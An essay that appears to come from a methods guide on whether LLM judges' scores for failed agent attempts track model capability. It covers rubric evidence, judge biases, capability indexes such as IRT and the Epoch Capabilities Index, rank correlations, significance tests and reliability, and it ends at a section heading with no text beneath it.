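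For 66 percent of the judges' labels, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall at the marked step. Some of this must be noise, because with 16 restarts on each side of a step, a real fall from 40 to 30 percent would be missed about a third of the time. Finding the first mistake is also a different task from grading a whole attempt, so a judge that does it badly could still grade well. But the disagreement does rule out giving an attempt credit for the share of its steps before the judge's first marked mistake.

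The chance of success also has problems as a measure of partial credit. It is zero at the end of every failed run, so the evaluator would have to give the agent extra time or measure the chance at an earlier step. It also depends on which agent continues the work, since a strong model might complete a half-finished program that a weak one could not. For this check, the same agent should probably continue every model's runs.

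Scoring failed attempts by their chance of success with more time can also reverse the order that a rubric would give. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the database changes in 596 failed τ-bench runs and found that only 66 contained a step that put the goal out of reach. In the others, the agent stopped with the goal still reachable. If one agent gives up immediately and another makes nine of ten required changes and then irreversibly cancels the wrong ticket, a rubric would give the second more credit. But the first would have the better chance of success with more time, because it did no damage. A rubric is probably the better choice for this check, since the premise about stronger models concerns how much of the work they get right.

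### Evidence from 792 biology runs

*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here that rubric scores carry information about failures. Spatial biology studies where in a tissue different genes are active. In each of the benchmark's 24 tasks, an agent receives raw data and a scientific question, and a program checks its final answer. Each task also has a rubric of "chokepoints", decisions that any plausible analysis should have to get right, such as comparing the correct groups of cells. Four judge models used these rubrics to score 792 runs by 11 models. Only 47 of the runs had passed.

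Passing runs averaged 72.2 percent on the rubrics and failing runs 45.8 percent. The scores are therefore related to success, but this gap doesn't show that they rank the failures correctly. In a more relevant comparison, between runs on the same task, runs tended to score higher when the model that produced them had better results across its repeated attempts at that task (correlation 0.34, 95 percent interval 0.15 to 0.51). The correlation is modest, and some of it may come from the passing runs, which the calculation included. Diks and colleagues conclude that small and moderate differences in rubric score are not reliable measures of scientific quality.

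The four judges agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.93. But all of them were OpenAI or Anthropic models, and they gave their highest average scores to models from those two companies. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged about 63 percent, and three Claude models averaged between 56 and 60. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 46.5 percent, although it had tied for the most passes, with 8 in 72 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 10 points higher with only 3 passes. These pass counts are too small to rank the models with much confidence, so the mismatch between scores and passes doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. Diks and colleagues point out that the mismatch could also come from the rubrics or the answer keys.

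Diks and colleagues then adjusted the rubric scores for the task, the automatic grade and whether the run had passed. The models' averages still ranged from 26.8 points below what those factors predicted to 11.6 points above. They suggest that writing style, model family and the judges' tendencies may explain these gaps. However, real partial progress would produce the same pattern, because two runs with the same failing grade can differ in how much of the analysis they got right, which is what the rubric is meant to measure.

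The researchers' own reading of 75 runs gives some support to the more favourable explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic models most often went wrong at the final decision, after doing much of the analysis well, while failures by xAI's models and Kimi tended to be shallower. But the reviewers picked those runs to cover particular kinds of case, not at random. The evidence would be more convincing if biologists scored a random set of failures without knowing which model produced each one.

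### Credit that the work did not earn

An attempt that produced nothing should get zero whether the score gives partial credit or estimates success. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that their judge sometimes gave such attempts credit. They ran 42 models on 233 agent tasks and used fixed rules to flag suspicious scores, such as credit for a run that had not created the required file. A second judge, from a different model family, then checked each flagged score against the record of what the agent had done. It found 143 positive scores that the record did not support, and Liu and colleagues reset them to zero. Of these, 86 went to runs stuck in a loop and 20 to runs in which the judge had apparently treated tool calls that never took place as real.

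The 12 open-weight models that Liu and colleagues ran on their own hardware received 124 of the 143 unsupported scores, or about ten each. The 30 commercial models received the other 19, less than one each. The open-weight models were generally weaker, so this kind of error raises the mean failure scores of weak models and lowers the correlation with capability. Checking that correlation could therefore help reveal the error. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from the fairly short context window that all the open-weight models had. The total of 143 is probably too low, since the second judge only looked at scores that the rules had flagged.

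A judge can also go wrong by scoring every rubric item from the same overall impression. A rubric score should combine separate judgements, so that an attempt with a correct diagnosis and a broken fix gets credit only for the diagnosis. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The scores on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the judges hardly distinguished between the criteria.

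These correlations don't prove that the judges scored every criterion from a single overall impression, because a more correct answer is often more complete too. But the judges' overall verdicts also followed their own criterion scores less closely than expected. Those scores explained about 74 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only about 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning turned off. The rest came from noise or something outside the rubric. All four judges are now old, and judges may be less likely to conflate specific yes-or-no criteria than broad qualities like style.

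Combining the verdicts into Elo ratings, which rank models by wins and losses, hid the problem in Feuer and colleagues' analysis because the criteria then appeared to explain almost all of the variation. Averaging each model's scores on failed attempts could similarly produce an orderly ranking even if the judge's scores for individual attempts follow its rubric poorly.

### Wrong answers compared in pairs

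Remeli and Hardt's main experiment comes close to testing whether a judge can rank models by their failures. They took five benchmarks with known answers, removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and collected answers from 10 to 27 models on each benchmark. A judge, gpt-oss-20b, saw two models' answers to the same question, without an answer key, and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt then combined these choices into a rating for each model with the Bradley-Terry method, which finds the strengths that best explain which model won each comparison.

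On four of the five benchmarks, the ratings ranked the models almost exactly as their accuracy did, with Spearman's ρ above 0.9. The agreement was weaker on SimpleQA, where the judge could answer only 4.9 percent of the questions. The overall agreement is impressive because in about 58 percent of the pairs, both answers were correct or both were incorrect, so correctness couldn't help the judge choose between them.

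Remeli and Hardt then recalculated the ratings using only those pairs. Kendall's τ fell from 0.80 to 0.68, which means that the ratings and accuracy still put 84 percent of model pairs in the same order. However, this result combines pairs of correct answers with pairs of incorrect ones, which they don't report separately. The judge might rank models well by their correct answers and poorly by their mistakes. The study therefore supports the idea that judges can detect capability when correctness is equal, but it doesn't show that they can do so from failures. Separating the two kinds of pair would require no new judgements and would be one of the most useful additions to the evidence for this check. Comparing two failures on the same task also avoids the problem of strong models failing mostly on hard tasks.

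Even a high correlation on pairs of incorrect answers would not show what the judge was responding to. Remeli and Hardt identified one cause, which they call *echo*. Some models keep writing after their final answer, either repeating the last sentence over and over or inventing a new question in the same format and answering that too. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, 65 percent of all answers contained echo. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 97.8 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Answers with echo were less likely to be correct, and the judge was less likely to prefer them.

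To test whether echo itself affected the judge, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs of answers without echo and added it to one answer in each pair by repeating the question and answer three times. The judge in this experiment, o3, originally preferred answer A in 65 percent of pairs. This fell to 29 percent when they added echo to A and rose to 81 percent when they added it to B. When one answer was correct and the other incorrect, the effect was much smaller and they could not distinguish it from zero. That comparison used only 108 pairs, so a moderate effect is still possible.

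If weaker models repeat themselves more often, a judge that penalizes repetition can rank the models correctly even when their answers are equally wrong. Repetition may be rare in the newest models, but untidy code or a confused summary could have the same effect. Some judges may even infer a model's general ability from transcripts of correct work. Remeli and Hardt found that adjusting for answer length and formatting barely changed their rankings, which suggests that those two features did not produce the rankings.

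An evaluator could run a similar experiment on failed attempts by making two copies of each failed patch, one with tidier comments and formatting and one with a working part of the fix removed. A judge that gives partial credit should score the damaged copy lower than the original and the tidied copy about the same. If tidying changes the score as much as removing working code does, polish could explain much of the correlation between the judge's scores and model capability.

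## Choosing the measure of capability

The check compares mean failure scores with the models' capability, which nobody can observe directly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a book on AI measurement, points out that a pass rate or an Elo rating is a claim about an underlying ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists formatting quirks, uneven answer labels and leaked test questions among the things that can affect a benchmark score without reflecting the intended ability. A high correlation therefore shows that the grader agrees with another fallible measurement, and its value as evidence depends on which measurement the evaluator picked.

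The evaluator could measure capability by the models' solve rates on the tasks that produced the failures, their solve rates on other tasks of the same kind, or a general index built from many benchmarks.

### Solve rates on the same tasks

A model's solve rate on the same tasks measures the skill those tasks need, and it requires no extra testing because the verifier has already marked every attempt. But the verifier's verdicts also determine which attempts count as failures and enter the model's average grader score, so an error in the verdicts affects both the solve rate and that average.

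Suppose two models each solve 50 of 100 tasks correctly, but the tests wrongly reject 2 of the first model's correct solutions and 10 of the second's. The recorded solve rates are then 48 and 40 percent. If the judge gives 85 to correct work and 40 to everything else, the models' mean scores on recorded failures are 41.7 and 47.5. The second model has the lower solve rate but the higher mean failure score, which lowers the correlation even though the models solved the same number of tasks and the judge made no mistakes. As the earlier example of mislabelled failures showed, tests that wrongly reject the same share of every model's correct solutions raise the correlation.

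The mix of tasks also affects both sides of the correlation. In the earlier invented example, a weak model failed 80 easy and 100 hard tasks, and a strong model failed 10 easy and 90 hard ones. Suppose a judge ignores the attempts and gives 30 to every failure on an easy task and 60 to every failure on a hard one, perhaps because the hard tasks produce longer patches. The weak model then averages 46.7 and the strong one 57, so the judge ranks them correctly. Comparing only the tasks that both models failed reveals the problem, because both then average 57. Taking solve rates from different tasks would not reveal it, since the strong model would probably solve more of those too.

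Same-task solve rates are also a poor yardstick on very hard tasks, where most models tie at zero.

### Solve rates on other tasks in the same domain

Measuring capability on held-out tasks keeps flaws in individual tasks from biasing the correlation. The easiest way is to split the benchmark at random, correlate failure scores from one half with solve rates from the other, then swap the halves and average the two correlations. An unfair test can then no longer lower a model's solve rate and raise its mean failure score in the same correlation. Both halves still share faults that affect the whole benchmark. For example, a model that saw the official solutions in training probably saw them for both halves.

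A separately built benchmark in the same domain is better, especially a private one that no developer could have trained on. It can also be easier than the tasks under study, which helps distinguish between models that all score zero on the harder set. However, it may require somewhat different skills, so a low correlation could come from that mismatch. For most uses of the check, a separate benchmark is probably still the best main measure.

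### Item response theory

Solve rates count every task equally and are comparable only between models that tried the same tasks. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates each test-taker's ability while taking account of how hard each question was. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives the standard version, the two-parameter logistic model:

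$$P(r_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ solves task $j$, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. The task's discrimination, $a_j$, is how sharply it separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it. If $a_j$ is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73 percent of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 27 percent of the time. If $a_j$ is 3, the figures are 95 and 5 percent.

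Nobody knows the models' abilities or the tasks' difficulties in advance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that the method estimates both together from a grid of results. In effect, it searches for the values that best explain which models solved which tasks.

When every model has tried every task, using the two-parameter model instead of plain scores hardly changes the ranking. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted it to several safety benchmarks, and on each one the estimated abilities ranked the models almost exactly as their plain scores did (ρ between 0.97 and 1.00). *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should say what they mean by capability, notes that two models with equal accuracy can still get different ability estimates if their errors fall on tasks with different discrimination.

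The bigger difficulty is the number of test-takers. A school exam may have thousands, but this check may have only six or fifteen AI models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting item response models by simulating results under 18,000 conditions, using task parameters and capability distributions from six well-known benchmarks. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could rank AI models unreliably when there were few of them or when their abilities didn't follow a bell curve, which may be common because AI models often cluster by generation.

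Adding tasks only partly makes up for having few models. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), more tasks with a fixed number of models improved the estimates of ability but did little for the estimates of difficulty and discrimination. One widely used program also failed on the largest sets, which the paper links to tasks with nearly identical patterns of results. A small pool of six models, for example, can produce only 64 different patterns of passes and failures, so a benchmark of 500 tasks must repeat many of them.

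*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) concludes, more optimistically, that 12 models are enough for stable estimates of difficulty. But its pool was unusually favourable, because the researchers deliberately chose models from across the whole range of capability. An evaluator with a dozen models chosen for convenience should probably use plain solve rates, and use item response theory only for indexes with far more data.

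### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method with funding from Google DeepMind. Model $m$'s expected score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the slope, which is steep when a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. The formula is the two-parameter model with a benchmark's average score in place of a single pass or fail.

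Ho and colleagues fitted the capability measure to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. The gaps are tolerable because different benchmarks were run on some of the same models. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B place all three benchmarks on one scale. A model gets a high value by doing well on benchmarks where other capable models score poorly.

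The formula fits equally well if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, so Epoch fixes the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The index has 41 component benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It now uses Bayesian modelling, which also shows how uncertain each value is, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

Some evidence suggests that the index predicts results better than a typical benchmark does. Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. On models left out of the fitting, the index explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, explained 75 percent, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62 percent. SWE-bench Verified did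 worse than guessing the average for every model, even though METR's tasks include a lot of software work. The samples were small, but this result suggests that a benchmark can be a poor measure of capability even when it covers the right subject.

The index's main weakness for this check is that it gives each model a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An accurate judge of failed code might therefore rank Claude models above their place in the index, which would lower its correlation with the index. Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which reduce this problem but may use as few as two benchmarks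 for a model.

The index isn't fully independent of the tasks either. SWE-bench Verified was one of its inputs, so if an evaluator runs the check on that benchmark's tasks, faulty tests would affect both sides of the correlation, though much less than if the evaluator used the benchmark's solve rates directly. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which inflates some models' values, and cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Values can change as new results are added, so an evaluator should record the date of the copy used. And because the index rates models, two coding agents built on the same model would get the same value, even if one has much better tools.

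Repeating the comparison with other measures is a sensible precaution. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the ECI to measure how far the models tested in academic papers lagged behind the best available. They checked whether their results depended on the choice of scale by also using Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings, which come from users' votes, and the Artificial Analysis intelligence index.

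### Comparing the judge with trivial predictors

Trying several measures is a less demanding test than it sounds, because most benchmarks rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median pairwise rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (A technical note on the same page counts 15 benchmarks and swaps the two category figures, apparently by mistake.) *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris et al., 2024) had earlier suggested that such high correlations reflect a small set of common abilities.

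The correlations also depend on which models are in the pool. Epoch points out that METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, which benchmarks are more likely to rank differently.

The check is easy to pass. A correlation of 0.7 between a coding judge's mean scores on failed attempts and model capability is about as strong as the correlation for a typical benchmark on an unrelated subject. Any quantity that has risen steadily across model generations would also correlate strongly with capability, even if it is unrelated to the quality of failed attempts.

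An evaluator should therefore repeat the calculation with simple substitutes for the judge's scores, such as each model's release date, the average length of its failed attempts, or its score on a benchmark from a distant field. If release date correlates with capability at 0.90 and the judge's scores at 0.85, the evaluator could have ranked the models better by release date alone.

A judge that loses to the calendar may still add something to it. A partial correlation measures how well the judge's scores ($J$) track capability ($C$) after allowing for what release date ($D$) already predicts:

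$$\rho_{JC\cdot D}=\frac{\rho_{JC}-\rho_{JD}\,\rho_{CD}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{JD}^2)(1-\rho_{CD}^2)}}$$

Suppose two judges' scores both correlate with capability at 0.85, and release date correlates with it at 0.90. The first judge's scores correlate with release date at 0.94 and the second's at 0.75. The partial correlations with capability, controlling for release date, are 0.03 and 0.61. Release date accounts for almost all of the first judge's correlation with capability, while the second judge's scores contain information about capability that the date doesn't. These numbers are invented, and estimates from a dozen models would be very uncertain.

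A partial correlation near zero after controlling for release date doesn't prove that the judge is bad. Newer models are usually more capable, so controlling for release date removes real differences in quality along with irrelevant ones. With this pool of models, we can't tell which of the two the judge's scores were tracking.

Choosing a better pool of models would help more than adjusting the statistics. Developers often release a large and a small model at about the same time, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, or Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. Gringras and Salahshoor use pairs like these, released within 90 days of each other, to separate a model's tier from its age. For each pair, an evaluator could average the judge's scores on the tasks that both models failed, then count how often the larger model's average is higher. If it usually is, release date could explain very little of the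 result, although the length and polish of the attempts still could.

The unrelated benchmark can also help show whether the judge responds specifically to partial progress on code. If so, the judge's scores should correlate more strongly with a held-out coding benchmark than with a test of, say, recognising places from photographs. If the two correlations are about the same, the judge may be responding to a general quality of stronger models. Psychologists call this a test of discriminant validity. It works best with models that have uneven strengths, because if the best coders are also best at everything else, the two correlations will be similar whatever the judge responds to.

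### Does capability have a natural scale?

Ranks discard the size of the gaps between models' index scores, but the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that those gaps mean very little. Saying that one model improved twice as much as another requires an interval scale, on which a unit represents the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. In the ECI, the assumed S-curve determines the unit. With a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit, and a rise from 50 to 88 percent counts as two.

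A different curve would produce different gaps between models, and we can't tell from the data which curve is right. According to the essay, Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at both ends, and it fitted about as well as the S-curve. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

Epoch takes a more favourable view of the scale, describing it as linear, so a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. But Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 might be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people were more impressed by the earlier jump. They suggest that releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made GPT-5 seem less dramatic, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable. The essay instead attributes the sizes of both jumps to the modelling assumptions.

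An evaluator can avoid this dispute by using ranks. Suppose four models have mean failure scores of 30, 40, 50 and 60, and time horizons of 10, 40, 160 and 640 minutes. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.89 with the horizons in minutes and 1 with their logarithms, and nobody can say which is closer to true capability. Spearman's ρ, which uses only ranks, is 1 in both cases. The choice between values and ranks matters less for the ECI, whose values correlate at about 0.97 with their own ranks, according to the essay.

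An evaluator who sets a pass mark still needs the judge's scores to be at the right level, and can check this even if general capability can only be ranked. If the pass mark is 60, the evaluator can take the attempts that scored above it and calculate the percentage that the verifier failed.

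## Computing the rank correlation and its uncertainty

The sample size for this correlation is the number of models, regardless of how many attempts the judge scored. An evaluator who grades 5,000 failed attempts by six models has six pairs of numbers to correlate. Grading another 5,000 attempts by the same models would make those numbers more precise but would not add any pairs. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), a test of bookkeeping for digital assets, states that its correlations are based on 12 models, not on individual attempts. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which correlates the scores of seven judges across several benchmarks, cautions that coefficients from so few judges describe only those seven.

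### Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ and ties

Spearman's ρ squares each model's difference in rank, so one model far out of place lowers it more than several models slightly out of place. Kendall's τ counts every reversed pair of models equally. Suppose one judge orders five of six models correctly but gives the weakest model the highest score, while a second judge never puts a model more than two places from its correct rank. Both can reverse 5 of the 15 pairs, giving each a τ of 0.33, but ρ would be 0.14 for the first judge and 0.60 for the second.

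A single model can therefore account for most of a shortfall in ρ. *EverydayBench* (2026) ranked 19 combinations of model and agent software on everyday digital work, by pass rate and by average score, and the two rankings correlated at 0.902. One combination, Qwen Code with GPT-6 Sol, came seventeenth on average score and eighth on pass rate. That nine-place difference accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.10 gap between ρ and 1. Plotting the models before interpreting a coefficient helps reveal such outliers.

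τ is easier to interpret, since a τ of 0.6 means that 80 percent of pairs are in the same order. It also tends to be lower than ρ. One swap of neighbours among six models gives a ρ of 0.943 and a τ of 0.867, so the two shouldn't be compared with each other. Spearman's ρ is probably the better headline figure because Faros used it for this check, with τ reported beside it.

Models that tie normally share the average of the ranks they occupy, as they do in *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of search models. Kendall's τ has a version for ties, known as τ-b:

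$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(N-T_x)(N-T_y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $Q$ is the number in opposite orders, and $N$ is the total number of pairs. $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the numbers of pairs tied on each measure.

Ties in the capability measure limit the rank correlation that even an excellent judge can achieve. In the spatial biology study by Diks and colleagues, 15 combinations of model and agent software made 72 attempts each. Three combinations passed 8 attempts each, four passed 4 each and four passed 3 each, so 15 of the 105 pairs tied. A judge that ordered every other pair correctly, but gave the tied systems different averages, would get a ρ of 0.978 and a τ-b of 0.926. These ties lower the maximum only slightly, but if ten of the fifteen combinations had passed nothing and the other five had each passed a different number of attempts, the best possible values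 would have been 0.84 and 0.76.

Discarding ties isn't a good solution because it changes what the coefficient describes. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared estimates of how much each step contributed to an agent's run. The median rank correlation within single runs was 0.60, but this covers only 29 of 43 runs because the correlation was undefined for the rest.

Some differences in mean failure score are too small to mean much, though exact ties are rare. Faros treats differences below about 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, as ties unless there is further evidence. In its audit of seven models, the mean failure scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Only about 10 of the 21 pairs differed by at least 0.07, but the other pairs still count fully towards ρ.

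### Could the agreement be chance?

If the judge's scores were unrelated to capability, every ordering of six independent models would be equally likely. There are 720 orderings, so a computer can run an exact permutation test by calculating ρ for each one and counting how many of these values match or exceed the observed ρ.

| ρ at least | Orderings out of 720 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1 | 0.001 |
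| 0.943 | 6 | 0.008 |
| 0.886 | 12 | 0.017 |
| 0.829 | 21 | 0.029 |

These probabilities are one-sided, which is appropriate because the hypothesis, set in advance, is that the correlation is positive. A two-sided test would double them, and a correlation of 0.829 would then not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. With four models, even perfect agreement has a one-sided probability of 1 in 24, or 0.042. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, correlations of 0.71 among seven judges were not statistically significant. Larger pools have too many orderings to list, so researchers sample them at random. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, used 200,000 random orderings for its test.

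Published results for this exact check are scarce, and the known ones come from researchers at Faros. Faros found a rank correlation of +0.94 across six models on patches from SWE-bench Pro, with a one-sided p-value of 0.008. Faros also reports that the result held with independently written rubrics. This is some evidence that it didn't depend on one rubric, but rescoring the same six models doesn't make the sample larger. The later test by Gerek and colleagues is more informative because it covered fifteen systems.

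A small probability only counts against the idea that scores and capability are unrelated. That is a low bar, given the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between ordinary benchmarks. A confidence interval is more useful, since it shows which other values of the correlation are plausible. The standard approximation converts the correlation $r$ to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

then adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ and converts the two ends back. For a correlation of 0.9 with ten models, $z$ is 1.47 and the margin is 0.74. The ends are 0.73 and 2.21, which convert back to correlations of 0.62 and 0.98. This method was designed for Pearson correlations. A common adjustment for Spearman's ρ multiplies the margin by $\sqrt{1+\rho^2/2}$, which makes the interval wider.

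| Models | 95% interval around 0.9 | Adjusted for ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 0.13 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.77 to 0.96 |

For the six-model correlation of 0.94, the simple interval runs from 0.56 to 0.99, and the adjusted interval starts at 0.38. Both intervals are crude with so few models, but they include 0.73. The result is therefore good evidence that the judge's scores are related to capability, but weak evidence that they track capability better than an unrelated benchmark would.

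Other studies show how many models are needed for a narrow interval. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the Epoch Capabilities Index with Chatbot Arena ratings for 53 models and found a Pearson correlation of 0.934, with an interval from 0.889 to 0.962. *Crypto Accounting Bench* tested 12 models and found a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between the average score and the share of tasks solved in at least one of three tries. The same method gives an interval from 0.29 to 0.92 for that correlation.

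### Models from the same family

These calculations assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer share training methods and often a writing style that may raise or lower the judge's scores. In the spatial biology study by Diks and colleagues, the adjusted rubric scores ranged from 20.9 points below expectation for one model family to 11.2 points above for another.

Coding agents can overlap even more, since several may run the same model. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark for single-cell biology, tested 17 combinations of model and agent software, but these included only 12 different models from six developers. For a ρ of 0.9, the simple interval would run from 0.74 to 0.96 with 17 independent systems and from 0.33 to 0.99 with six. The right width is somewhere in between, because one developer's models can differ a lot in capability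 and each adds some information.

The permutation test has the same problem. If six models consisted of three near-identical pairs, the pairs could be ordered in only six ways, so perfect agreement would happen by chance one time in six rather than one time in 720.

An evaluator can allow for shared families by resampling. To cover the choice of tasks as well, each round should redraw both:

1. Draw developers at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original pool. Include all of a developer's models each time it comes up.
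2. Draw tasks in the same way, keeping all the models' attempts on a task together.
3. Recalculate the mean failure scores, the capability measure if it comes from those tasks, and ρ.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

Redrawing only the tasks shows how the ranking of these particular models might change with other tasks. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) did this 50,000 times for 24 systems that built financial models on 48 tasks. The new rankings had an average ρ of 0.972 with the original, and the same system came first in more than 99.9 percent of them. But the same five systems made up the top five in only 22 percent, a figure more useful than the correlation to an evaluator choosing a shortlist.

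Redrawing developers works badly when there are few of them. The seven models in Faros's audit came from three developers, so one draw in nine would contain only one developer. Redrawing also duplicates models, which creates artificial ties. With fewer than about eight developers, it is probably better to leave out one developer at a time and report every resulting ρ, so that readers can see whether the correlation depends on one company's models.

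### The spread of capability in the pool

The same judge will get a higher correlation on a pool of very different models than on a pool of similar ones. Suppose mean failure scores rise in a straight line with capability, with the same amount of random error for every model. If the correlation is $r$ and the standard deviation of capability is then multiplied by $u$, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

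Halving the spread ($u = 0.5$) lowers a correlation of 0.9 to 0.45/0.627, or 0.72, and doubling it raises the correlation to 0.97, although the judge is equally accurate in all three cases. The formula is for Pearson correlations and is only a guide for rank correlations, but these behave similarly because errors are more likely to swap the order of two models when they are close in capability.

This is an old problem in machine translation, where researchers validate automatic metrics by correlating them with human ratings of translation systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that a few systems much better or worse than the rest could produce a high correlation even when a metric ordered the remaining systems poorly. The study used Pearson correlation, which is especially sensitive to outliers. Using ranks limits the effect of a single outlier, but adding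 several very weak models to a pool still creates many pairs that almost any judge would order correctly.

Evaluators usually need to compare models that are close in capability. A judge can rank a wide pool of models well and still be of little use for choosing among the best of them. Faros averaged a judge's scores on patches that passed no tests, for four current systems that solved between 58 and 68 percent of the selected tasks. The system with a 60 percent solve rate scored highest, and one with a 66 percent solve rate scored lowest. Four systems are too few to prove much, and patches that passed no tests are an unusual subset of failures.

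The practical response is to report the range of capability beside ρ and repeat the calculation for only the models the evaluator wants to compare. The interval will be wider because there are fewer models, which accurately reflects how little the data show about close comparisons.

### Noise and the highest correlation to expect

A model's mean failure score depends partly on accidents, such as which tasks the evaluator chose, how well each attempt happened to go and how the judge happened to score it. The *reliability* of these averages is the share of the variation between models that does not come from such accidents. If the errors in the judge's averages and in the capability measure are unrelated, then

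$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_J R_C}$$

where $R_J$ and $R_C$ are the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the square root is 0.85. A judge whose scores would track capability perfectly without noise should then be expected to reach only about 0.85, though a small sample may exceed it by luck. An evaluator who saw 0.80 and blamed the judge for the whole shortfall would be mistaken.

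To estimate reliability, the evaluator can split the tasks into random halves, calculate each model's average on each half and correlate the two sets of averages. A correlation of $h$ between halves implies a reliability of $2h/(1+h)$ for the full set, so 0.67 between halves implies 0.80. *How GUI Agents Fail* split its tasks this way 1,000 times. For one measure of how agents recovered after leaving the expected path, the average rank correlation between halves was 0.78 with concise instructions and 0.44 with detailed ones. Reliability can evidently change a lot with the set-up, so evaluators should measure it for each new one.

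Extra attempts and tasks usually reduce noise more than extra judging does. In the spatial biology study, the average standard deviation of scores was 5.3 points across judges grading the same run and 8.7 points across repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, also warns that averaging repeated calls to a judge leaves any bias in place.

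Extra attempts are most useful for strong models, which fail least often. If scores on failed attempts have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the mean is 2.8 points with 82 failures and 4.7 points with 28. The ranking is therefore often least certain at the top. The capability measure can be noisy too. In the spatial biology study, a system that passed 3 of 72 runs has a 95 percent interval of 1.4 to 11.6 percent for its pass rate, which includes the leading systems' rate of 11.1 percent.

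Dividing the observed correlation of 0.80 by the ceiling gives 0.94, an estimate of the correlation without noise. An evaluator who reports the corrected figure should also report the original, because with about ten models the reliabilities are rough estimates and the corrected value can exceed 1. The correction also fails when the two measures share errors, as happens when the same faulty tests determine both the failures and the solve rates.

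### Ranking models and ranking single attempts

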